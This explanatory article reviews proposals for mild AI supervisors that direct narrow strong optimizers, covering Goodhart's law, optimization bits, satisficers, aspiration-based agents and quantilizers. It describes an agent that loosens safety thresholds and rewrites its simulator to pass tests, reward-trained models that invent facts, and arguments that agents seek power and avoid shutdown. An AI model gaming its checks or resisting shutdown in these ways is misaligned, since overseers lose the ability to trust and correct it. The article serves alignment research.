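# Satisficing AI Supervisors with Narrow Strong Optimizers

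## The proposed arrangement and the problem it answers

A satisficing supervisor with narrow strong optimizers is a proposed design for advanced AI that splits work between two layers. The upper layer is a general agent, the supervisor, which sets tasks, calls tools and decides what to do with their results. It settles for results that are good enough. The lower layer consists of narrow optimizers, which search hard for high-scoring solutions, but only within one limited kind of problem, such as laying out a chip or drawing up a staff roster. The design keeps strong optimization out of the only system that has broad reach over the world.

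The design is a family of proposals by different authors. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers are agents that pick at random from the better options. Holden Karnofsky's tool AI is software that displays answers and leaves every action to its user. Eric Drexler's AI services deliver bounded results for bounded tasks. The post *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a way to get good-enough outputs from a powerful, untrusted optimizer. The two-layer arrangement needs both a limit on how hard an agent optimizes, as in Taylor's proposal, and a limit on what the software gets to do, as in Karnofsky's and Drexler's.

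For example, a supervisor that runs a hospital might call a solver to plan next month's roster, and the solver ranks a million staff rosters by wage cost. Wage cost is the proxy, the measurable score that a system optimizes in place of what people want. The hospital wants safe care at a price it can afford, from nurses who will still be working there next year. The score leaves out fatigue, which makes fatigue a hidden cost, meaning harm or lost value that the proxy does not count.

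Real rostering has this gap too. Klyve, Senthooran and Wallace (2022), in *Nurse rostering with fatigue modelling*, argue that the usual work rules over-simplify the causes of fatigue, so nurses still suffer from lack of sleep. The scheduler in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) scores overtime and night assignments, but its benchmark omits limits on consecutive working days and longer recovery periods. Nearly 92% of shift-working nurses report symptoms of fatigue, and a third acknowledge fatigue-related clinical errors within six months, according to *Data‐Driven Scheduling Strategies to Minimize Fatigue in Rotating Night‐Shift Nurses*.

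Fatigue can be added to the score. Klyve and colleagues did this using a validated model of human sleep, and found that a solver could significantly reduce the worst cases. But tailoring shifts to each nurse's biology raised a question of fairness between nurses, which managers would then have to settle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the more general point that designers can typically patch any failure they have already identified, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

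### Goodhart's law

When someone strongly optimizes a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the real aim. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) quotes his original remark that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

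In the roster example, the cheaper rosters that human planners draw up may well be the better ones, because a careful planner avoids needless overtime and overlapping shifts. But a roster can also be cheap because it wears people out. Once there are no idle hours left to cut, the only way to make a roster cheaper is to take away something the score does not count, like the rest day after a run of night shifts. So the closer a roster is to the top of the ranking, the more of its savings are likely to come from cuts of this kind.

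Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. In regressional Goodhart, the mildest, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the aim, so the top-scoring option is predictably worse than its score suggests. In causal Goodhart, the correlation does not survive intervention. A hospital may notice that its well-run wards have low wage bills, because few of their nurses call in sick, and then find that cutting the bill does not make a ward run better. Extremal Goodhart begins when the search leaves the range in which anyone observed the correlation, for example by selecting the cheapest of a million rosters when nobody has ever worked one like it. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent games the score on purpose, as ward managers might if they learned what the solver rewards and skewed the figures they give it. Demski and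 Garrabrant worry especially about the extremal kind, because it may not appear at all under weak optimization and so may come without warning.

### Optimization pressure in bits

"Strong" needs a measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* supplies one. Rank all the possibilities by the preferences of the process in question, find the fraction q that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take the logarithm:

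optimization pressure = log₂(1/q) bits

Each bit halves the set of acceptable options. The cheapest roster in a million has q = 1/1,000,000, which gives log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. A random pick from the cheapest tenth has q = 1/10, which gives log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Real solvers can apply many more than 20 bits. Klyve and colleagues allow four options a day (three shifts and a day off) over 42 days, which gives about 1.93 × 10²⁵ conceivable sequences for a single nurse. Picking the single best sequence would take 84 bits, though work rules already exclude many of them.

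The figure describes how rare the result is, regardless of how much computing went into finding it. It also depends on the starting point. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, assumes a default distribution of outcomes to compare against, and the choice of distribution matters a good deal in practice. The cheapest of a million random shuffles of shifts and the cheapest of a million rosters from experienced planners both represent 20 bits, but working a month on one would be very different from working a month on the other.

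Machine-learning researchers mostly use a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved a system's distribution of outputs from where it began. The two measures agree exactly for a random pick from the top fraction q. For "best-of-n" sampling, where a system draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the standard formula is log(n) − (n−1)/n in natural units. When n is a million, this gives 12.8 units, or 18.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can greatly overstate the divergence. In one example, the real divergence never exceeds one bit, however large n gets, because the system in effect has only two answers to choose between. Similarly, a million near-copies of two rosters leave a solver almost nothing to select on, so the figure of 20 bits applies only if the million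 rosters really differ.

### How much pressure a proxy can bear

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 100 cheapest of the million rosters, and no others, would exhaust the night staff badly enough to endanger patients. A roster picked at random from the full million is dangerous one time in 10,000. Picking at random from the cheapest 100,000 applies 3.3 bits of pressure and multiplies the risk by ten, to one in 1,000. Picking the cheapest roster applies the full 20 bits and multiplies the original risk by 10,000, which makes danger certain.

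That is the most favorable case for restraint, and it depends on where the bad rosters fall in the proxy's ranking. If the proxy's errors are well behaved, searching harder finds better options. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the real goal plus an error. They find that when both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising without limit as selection on the proxy tightens. On a bell curve, a random pick from the top tenth scores on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. If real value makes up three quarters of the score's variance and independent error the rest, three quarters of that difference is real improvement, which a mild agent gives up without gaining anything in return.

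But when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve, a very high score is more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge success. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case in which the error also tends to be largest where true value is lowest, and find that the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum as selection becomes stricter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) used simulations to test the case where error is independent of true value, keeping the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples (16 bits of selection). With bell-curve errors, true value rose throughout that range.

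Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand which kind of error a given proxy has. Because the real aim has no formula, nobody can inspect the tail of the error, and nobody can locate the breaking point before optimization passes it. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The argument is strongest for a general agent, whose proxy leaves many dimensions of human life unconstrained, and weaker for a roster solver, because people can write down most of what might go wrong and test for it. The two-layer arrangement relies on this difference.

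Experiments with language models have produced less dramatic results than the worst-case theory describes. Developers commonly train these models against a reward model, a learned score that stands in for human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured the effect of stronger training, using a separate "gold" reward model to represent true quality. True quality first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. In a newer experiment with small models, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), by Wang, Du and colleagues, found that between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score did not reflect true quality. True quality levelled off but never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

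Neither scorer checked facts, and what the models learned depended on what each scorer rewarded. One gave higher scores to confident specifics, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of probes. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

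Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a penalty that limits optimization pressure by keeping the trained model close to its starting point. This partly supports the reasoning behind a mild supervisor. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that such a penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because limiting the average pressure does not rule out rare, extreme choices. Some policy will always combine an enormous score with a small penalty and low true value.

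The evidence behind a score also limits how much pressure is worth applying. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study scores learned from M pairwise comparisons, where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given request and K is the permitted divergence. The expected true gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

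where σ is the standard deviation of true value. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so pressure beyond roughly log(pM) buys nothing and risks harm. Put in bits, a pressure of b bits calls for something like 2ᵇ relevant comparisons. If the hospital replaced wage cost with a score learned from head nurses' choices between pairs of rosters, about ten relevant comparisons would support a pick from the top tenth, and the best of a million would need about a million. These are orders of magnitude from an idealized model, but the predicted shape fitted the experiments closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

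Maximizers, at the far end of the scale, always take the option with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a maximizer knows its environment well, its proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about what its designers want in order to keep outcomes above a safety threshold. Here a is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. In a complex world a is tiny, so the required information is enormous. The proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about one outcome's value from another's, or at most that outcomes come in groups of equal value, but real preferences have far more structure than that.

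A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, points the other way. However little information the designers supply, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than one with no information. The result does not show how to find that level.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the two-layer arrangement needs all four of the following premises, and each has serious critics.

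1. *The supervisor can be mild and stay mild.* Mild optimization is any way of pursuing a goal that stops short of maximizing. In the example from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an AI that someone asks to paint one car pink paints one car and stops. The difficulty is that building a maximizer, and letting it do the job, may also count as good enough.

2. *Designers can confine strong search to a bounded domain.* The solver has to rank rosters and do nothing else, which excludes altering the payroll data that its score depends on. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent at an electricity company whose score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes.

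3. *The tools' outputs and the supervisor's training do not carry the pressure back.* If the supervisor approves whichever roster the solver ranks first, 20 bits of selection reach the wards, however relaxed the supervisor is. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general danger with an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that look like mere moneymaking and are ruinous in ways its goal does not register. Training can bring the pressure back by another route, if it rewards the supervisor for the results it gets.

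4. *The whole works well enough that people do not replace it with a single strong agent.* Marklund and colleagues concede that limits on capability also limit the value an AI system can produce. A hospital whose supervisor accepts decent rosters competes for money and staff with hospitals whose systems may accept only the cheapest, and its managers can see the difference in wages long before they see the difference in fatigue.

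## What it means for an agent to settle for enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, looks at options one after another, takes the first that reaches it, and stops searching.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives an algorithm for doing this when an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown success rates. The agent takes the action with the best average reward so far if that average is above a threshold R, and otherwise tries an action at random. An animal that needs to find food about once every two days would have an R of 0.5 or higher.

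Simon was worried about the effort of searching, not the danger of finding something too good. When the rule is used for safety, its effect depends on where the threshold R is set. If R lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best one passes, and satisficing is the same as optimizing. For example, a hospital that sets its maximum acceptable wage bill just above the lowest achievable one is effectively minimizing its wage bill.

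The order of the search also matters, because two agents that each take the first acceptable option can end up with different results. A planner who starts from last month's roster and swaps shifts until the wage bill is within budget will stop at something much like last month's roster. A solver that starts from an empty ward and adds nurses until it reaches the legal minimum will stop at that minimum. The stopping rule applies a predictable amount of optimization pressure only if the options come up in random order. In that case, the pressure is about 3.3 bits when one roster in ten is acceptable.

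Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also study a more cautious variant, which scores each action by n(E − R), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, E is its average reward, and R is the average that counts as good enough. Suppose one action has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another has averaged 0.6 over two. If R is 0.3, both are good enough and score 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent chooses the first, which it has tested more, even though the second has a higher average. If R is 0.7, neither is good enough and they score −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent explores the second. This preference for familiar actions when they are good enough is closer to what people want from a mild supervisor than the bare stopping rule is.

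### Four versions and their hard cases

Write U for the score that a plan earns and E[U] for its expected value. "Good enough" can then mean at least four things:

- *A threshold.* Any plan with E[U] ≥ t is acceptable. This is the usual meaning of "satisficer" in AI safety.
- *A capped utility.* Any score above a cap c counts as c, and the agent maximizes E[min(U, c)].
- *Stopping after success.* The agent works until some condition holds, then does nothing until it gets a new task.
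- *A band.* E[U] has to lie between a floor and a ceiling.

An AI asked to paint one car pink might have a capped utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the agent still has a reason to continue because it can never be certain that the first car is pink. As Arbital points out, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. The agent might add another coat, then post a guard, then make a few thousand spare pink cars in case something is wrong with the first. If each extra unit of energy slightly improves the chance of success, the agent has a reason to use all the energy there is, so capping its utility doesn't limit its effort.

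One repair is to penalize the agent for its effort or side effects, so that tiny further improvements are no longer worth pursuing. This helps if the penalty measures the right thing. But the penalty then becomes part of what the agent optimizes, which is likely to cause pathologies too, according to Arbital: an agent that tries as hard as possible to drive its measured impact to zero will look for weird ways to do so, and is likely to find any flaw in the measure.

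Thresholds have the opposite weakness. Suppose the hospital has to save $10,000 a month, and U is the number of dollars saved. Renegotiating a supply contract saves $10,000 for certain. A gamble offers a one-in-10,000 chance of saving $200 million, which is $20,000 in expectation. If the agent accepts any plan with expected savings of at least $10,000, both plans pass and it has no reason to prefer the contract. If its utility is capped at $10,000, the gamble is worth only $1 and the contract is worth $10,000, so it chooses the contract. If it accepts only plans with expected savings between $9,000 and $11,000, it rejects this gamble but accepts the same gamble with half the prize.

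Combining a cap with a threshold deals with both problems. The agent scores the car as 1 or 0 and accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. Long shots now fail, and painting the car in the ordinary way is enough. But the rule still permits far too much. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, whatever it does to the rest of the world, and a plan that hands the job to a maximizer may pass too. Stuart Armstrong made this complaint in the title of his 2015 LessWrong post, "Satisficers' undefined behaviour".

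A satisficer's safety depends mostly on how it chooses among the acceptable plans. In the earlier roster example, a random pick from the cheapest 100,000 rosters was far safer than the single cheapest one, yet a satisficer with the same threshold could make either choice. It is also not easy to stop an agent from choosing the top-ranked plan, because at many points in its reasoning, taking the top-ranked candidate is no harder than taking a random good one.

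Stopping after success limits how long an agent works, but not what it does before then or what it leaves running afterwards. The agent also has to recognize success. If it must be certain before it stops, it will keep working for ever smaller gains in confidence, so the stopping condition needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough.

Language models have trouble with this in practice. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models choose the settings for physics simulations, experts read the models' reasoning and categorized their failures. Some models found settings that worked early, then kept searching for the "optimal solution", although they had been told that every attempt added to the total computation. Others chose resolutions far finer than the problem needed, like the extra coats of paint. But some stopped too early, accepting a result as soon as the simulation converged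 and ignoring warning signs in the other diagnostics. So the difficulty seems to be in judging what is enough, and not simply a drive to do more. These failures occurred in a technical task, and do not measure how a supervisor with wide powers would behave.

A band is the most natural model of things people want to keep at the right level, such as body temperature or the number of nurses on a ward. Overshooting counts as a failure, so the agent gains nothing from more. But this fails if the agent maximizes its chance of being inside the band, because it is then a capped maximizer again, with a score of 1 inside and 0 outside. A narrow band can also take a lot of optimization to hit, even when the target seems modest. If one outcome in a million falls inside the band, reaching it takes about 20 bits of optimization.

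Some applied work uses only part of the idea. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes "satisficing alignment", a method that maximizes one primary reward and keeps the others above set thresholds while a language model generates its answer. A hospital scheduler built this way would find the cheapest roster with an acceptable fatigue score. This is better than ignoring fatigue, but the search still pushes the primary reward as high as it can, and the thresholds add no protection against harms that neither score measures.

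### Aspiration-based agents

The most developed version of the band comes from a group that includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives a planning algorithm for an agent whose model of its environment consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. An evaluation metric goes up or down at each step, with no assumption that more is better. The user supplies an aspiration, which is a range in which the metric's expected total should fall. With a single metric, the algorithm works as follows.

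1. *Find what is feasible.* Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state, by following a minimizing policy or a maximizing one. It does the same for each action. Every value in between is reachable by some mixture.
2. *Choose a free action.* The agent may pick any action, by any method. If the aspiration does not fit inside that action's feasible interval, the agent shifts it by the smallest distance that makes it fit, and shrinks it if it is too wide.
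3. *Counteract.* If the shifted aspiration is too low, the agent also picks an action that can reach higher, and shifts the aspiration into that action's interval. If it is too high, it picks one that can reach lower. It then randomizes between the two actions so that the average lands inside the original aspiration, giving the free action as much probability as this allows.
4. *Pass the aspiration on.* After acting, the agent takes the midpoint of the chosen action's aspiration and notes where it lies in that action's feasible interval, say a quarter of the way up. It finds the point a quarter of the way up the new state's interval, and centers a copy of the aspiration there, shrunk if necessary. Then it chooses again.

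As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ward needs five or six extra shifts covered over a weekend. On Friday the supervisor can message the hospital's own nurses, which brings two volunteers half the time and none otherwise, or it can take an agency's block of eight shifts. On Saturday it can book up to four more shifts one by one.

Saturday's feasible interval is 0 to 4. Messaging the nurses brings one volunteer on average, so its interval is 1 to 5, and the agency block's is 8 to 12. The supervisor freely chooses to message the nurses. Its aspiration of 5 to 6 does not fit, so it shifts down to 4 to 5. The counteracting action is the agency block, where the aspiration becomes 8 to 9. If p is the probability of messaging the nurses, the lower ends have to average 5:

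4p + 8(1 − p) = 5, so p = 3/4

The upper ends then average 6, as they should. If the supervisor messages the nurses, the midpoint of its aspiration is 4.5, which is seven eighths of the way from 1 to 5. Seven eighths of the way from 0 to 4 is 3.5, so Saturday's aspiration is 3 to 4. If it takes the block instead, the midpoint is 8.5, which is one eighth of the way up, so Saturday's aspiration is 0 to 1.

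| What happens on Friday | Probability | Saturday's aspiration | Weekend total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nurses volunteer | 3/8 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |
| Nobody volunteers | 3/8 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| The agency supplies its block | 1/4 | 0 to 1 | 8 to 9 |

The average total is between 5 and 6, as the algorithm guarantees if the model of the environment is correct and the original aspiration was feasible. Yet the total misses the target on five weekends in eight, and the ward is short of staff on three of those five. Surpluses and shortages don't cancel out on a ward as they do over weeks of restocking a cupboard, so an average is a poor target for staffing. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose aspirations stay close to the original one. This reduces the variation, but it is an extra criterion that the guarantee doesn't cover. The agent can also drift towards a maximum without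 ever aiming for one. In this example, once it has messaged the nurses, it has to book three or four of the four available shifts.

Compared with a threshold, though, the band leaves less room for extremes. An agent whose ceiling equals the highest feasible total starts as a satisficer, but the shrinking can still lower its ceiling in later steps. A ceiling also helps with the pink car problem. If the metric is 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, and the aspiration is 0.95 to 0.99, then raising the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999 is no improvement, since both are too high. The slightly absurd drawback is that an agent whose ordinary method is too reliable may sometimes have to leave the car unpainted.

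The guarantee leaves open how the agent chooses the free action, so safety criteria can guide that choice. One criterion that Dima and colleagues propose, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if something inside it broke. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar work. They advise against strictly minimizing any of these, for the same reason they avoid maximizing the metric, and prefer soft weights that keep some randomness. They think a random choice among adequate actions is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". That holds if harmful options are rare among the adequate ones, which depends on the task.

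Preparing the algorithm takes work proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, so it is practical wherever somebody can write down the model. Nobody has such a model of a hospital, let alone of the wider world in which a general supervisor would act. The group reports early signs that reinforcement learning can approximate the needed quantities for a single metric. It also mentions that an agent that maximizes some overall objective could set the aspirations by breaking its work into subtasks and choosing a band for each. That would reverse the two-layer arrangement by putting the maximizer in charge of the mild agents.

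### Whether satisficers seek power

Even a supervisor that settles for enough might tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that agents tend to do this because more power lets them reach more outcomes, so more of the goals they might have lead them to seek power. In their account, the tendency does not come from maximizing.

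Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings. A ghost eats the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer chooses immediate death in the two that give death a 10 and stays alive in the other four. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps options open.

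If a satisficer replaces the maximizer, it picks at random among the endings whose utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 7, only the ending worth 10 passes, so the satisficer behaves exactly like the maximizer. With a threshold of 3, two endings pass. Death is one of them in four of the six orders, and the satisficer then survives half of the time. In the other two orders it always survives. Its average chance of survival over the six orders is (4 × ½ + 2 × 1)/6, or two thirds. With a threshold of 0, every ending passes and the chance is again two thirds, so lowering the threshold doesn't change the average. If survival led to 1,000 endings instead of two, the average chance would be 1,000/1,001 for both agents.

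The general theorem concerns decision rules that people can "retarget" by changing a setting, such as the utility function. Suppose that for every setting under which an agent favors a small set of outcomes A, there are n rearranged settings under which it favors a larger set B, and that these rearranged settings are all distinct and allowed. Then, within each family of rearrangements, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The rule does not have to be rational, since picking an outcome at random also satisfies the condition. A rule that always picks A regardless of its setting does not satisfy it.

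How far the theorem applies to a real supervisor depends on several conditions. The agent has to choose among outcomes and be able to bring them about. A player who presses buttons at random does not reach a random ending, because the ghost eats him early on. The theorem also counts goals by rearranging utilities and gives every rearrangement equal weight, but people do not choose goals that way. A hospital, for example, would never give its supervisor a goal that swaps the value of a well-staffed ward with that of an empty one. The theorem can allow a narrower set of settings, but the rearranged versions must stay within that set, and nobody has shown that they do for the goals people really use.

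Still, part of the argument applies to a supervisor in particular, because a supervisor is useful for being retargetable, meaning that people can direct it at almost any task. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. They also warn against inferring a trained agent's goals directly from its reward function, since reward shapes a network during training without ensuring that the network pursues reward afterwards.

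A more basic objection is about how much power the agent would want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strongest claim.

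This objection is especially strong for mild agents. In Pac-Man, "power" means not dying in the next few seconds, and a supervisor that stays switched on until the roster is done has power in the same sense. If most outcomes an agent can reach require a lot of power and it chooses among them without preference, it will usually choose one that does. But a plan that saves $10,000 does not need much power, and an agent that takes the first adequate plan it finds may never consider the others.

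*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but it does not defend the full argument for AI catastrophe. It argues that the idea is more likely to predict agents' behavior when they have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. On that view, a supervisor's behavior depends on its opportunities to gain power as well as on its threshold for enough.

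The theorem does not cover rules that favour certain options regardless of the goal, so such rules may avoid its conclusion. An aspiration-based agent that chooses its free action for low disordering potential has this kind of bias, although a demanding enough aspiration would still force it to seek whatever power the task requires. Quantilizers get their bias from the base distribution, which is based on what people ordinarily do.

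## Quantilizers: choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives each possible action a probability. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, D might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a proxy score U, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of those at random.

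Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact rule for Q(a), the probability that the agent takes action a:

- Above the cutoff, Q(a) = D(a)/q.
- At the cutoff, Q(a) is whatever probability remains.
- Below the cutoff, Q(a) = 0.

Suppose a planner chooses among four rosters, ordered from most to least expensive, with base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With q = 0.1, the cheapest roster gets 0.05/0.1, or 50%. The second cheapest would get 0.15/0.1, or 150%, but only 50% remains, so it gets that and the other two get nothing. If several actions tie at the cutoff, Carey orders them arbitrarily. Turner and Tadepalli give a version that divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

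With q = 1, the agent samples actions from the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under that distribution.

### The guarantee

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely. Those at the cutoff can't exceed that ratio, because the actions at or above the cutoff have a total base probability of at least q.

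Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is zero or more. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q

If ordinary rosters cause $100 of unscored harm on average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. The bound holds for every possible hidden cost c, so nobody has to specify c or even know what it consists of. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. An apple picked at random is very likely fine, and nobody has to inspect it to know that.

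No other rule gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer while guaranteeing that expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden harms are. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the guarantee fails when all the hidden harm comes from that action. Any rule that keeps the guarantee must therefore cap every action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under this cap by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as allowed, then the second, and so on until the probability runs out.

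This rules out some natural alternatives. Many learning algorithms maximize a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for imitating people. Carey points out that such a rule may settle on a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, that action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on its hidden harm. The cap also limits the rare, extreme choices that divergence penalties in training leave open.

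*Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule from Goodhart's law. It assumes that U overestimates the true value by at most k on average under the base distribution, and that an adversary decides where the overestimates fall. The best choice is then a quantilizer, whose expected true value is at least E_Q[U] − k/q, or doing nothing if that lower bound is negative.

The floor gives a way to pick q. Suppose the savings from ordinary cost-cutting plans follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000, and k is $100.

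| q | Expected savings | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| 0.1 | $17,550 | $1,000 | $16,550 |
| 0.025 | $23,380 | $4,000 | $19,380 |
| 0.01 | $26,650 | $10,000 | $16,650 |
| 0.001 | $33,670 | $100,000 | −$66,330 |

The best of these is q = 0.025, but k is a guess about costs that nobody measures. If k is really $1,000, the floor at q = 0.025 drops to −$16,620, and q = 0.1 would have been a better choice, with a floor of $7,550.

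### Small risks over many decisions

Suppose a planner's ordinary choices cause a disaster once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the risk rises to at most one in 10,000 per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster can reach

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The planner's own risk over the same number of decisions is about 0.1%.

That calculation assumes each disaster comes from a single bad decision. Suppose instead that a ward becomes dangerous only if three decisions all go a particular way, and each goes that way 1% of the time in ordinary planning. The base probability is again one in a million, but a 0.01-quantilizer that takes the decisions one at a time might make all three outcomes certain. If it chose one plan for all three decisions, the risk would still be at most one in 10,000.

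In a more extreme case, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. With q = 0.5 at every step, any particular sequence of trades could become certain. If another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran the record as code, the trades could spell out a harmful program. This scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that a weak limit on each step can leave the whole sequence unlimited. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

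Choosing whole plans at once restores the guarantee but allows little optimization. A total cap of 100 allows log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of optimization pressure. A supervisor that spread this evenly over 1,000 decisions would have 0.0066 bits for each. That corresponds to q = 0.995, so it could discard just under half a percent of the options each time.

The limit is much looser if hidden costs add up across decisions. The supervisor can then use q = 0.01 every time, and its total expected cost stays within 100 times the base cost. Assuming that costs add up may be fair for overtime or wasted supplies, but it is hard to check for costs that nobody has identified.

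### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

So far, the hidden part of an action's value has always been a cost. Carey considers what happens without this assumption. In that version, an action's true value is U + I, where I is a hidden effect that may be good or bad, and its average under the base distribution is at least −k. The best available guarantee depends on the range of I:

- If I is never above zero, a quantilizer has the best guarantee, with a floor of E_Q[U] − k/q.
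- If I can be as high as c, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but its floor is lower by c(1 − q)/q.
- If I can't fall below −c but has no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either a maximizer, with a floor of max U − c, or pure imitation, with a floor of E_D[U] − k.
- If I has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a floor.

Hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average, making the harms hard to notice. A careful planner might pair each new nurse with an experienced one, a benefit that wage cost doesn't measure. Suppose 99% of ordinary rosters have hidden benefits worth $10,000, while the other 1% do $990,000 of hidden harm. The two cancel on average, so the planners' overall record looks fine. If the harmful 1% are also the cheapest, a 0.01-quantilizer picks only from those and loses $990,000 every time. Without a limit on the hidden benefits and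 harms, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The condition that hidden effects only subtract is therefore demanding. People's ordinary work does a lot of good that the score doesn't measure, and a general supervisor's actions might also have large long-run effects that people can't foresee. MIRI's summary also notes that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. These are worst cases, though. If hidden benefits are unrelated to the score, selecting on the score leaves their average unchanged.

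Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing. In Mountain Car, the task was to drive a car out of a valley, but the score rewarded being far to the right instead of finishing. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the game's own score, and a hidden penalty applied to trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

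Ordinary reinforcement learning earned high scores in all three games but did badly at the real task. Quantilizers, which learned to imitate only the highest-scoring recordings, did better at the real task in all three. They didn't reliably beat imitation of all the recordings, though. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in Hopper, while the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

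This fits the theory poorly, because Video Pinball was the only game of the three in which hidden effects could only subtract. Carey notes that the theorems describe an exact quantilizer, while the tested programs learned an approximation from a limited sample. The pinball sample had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games.

### Where the base distribution comes from

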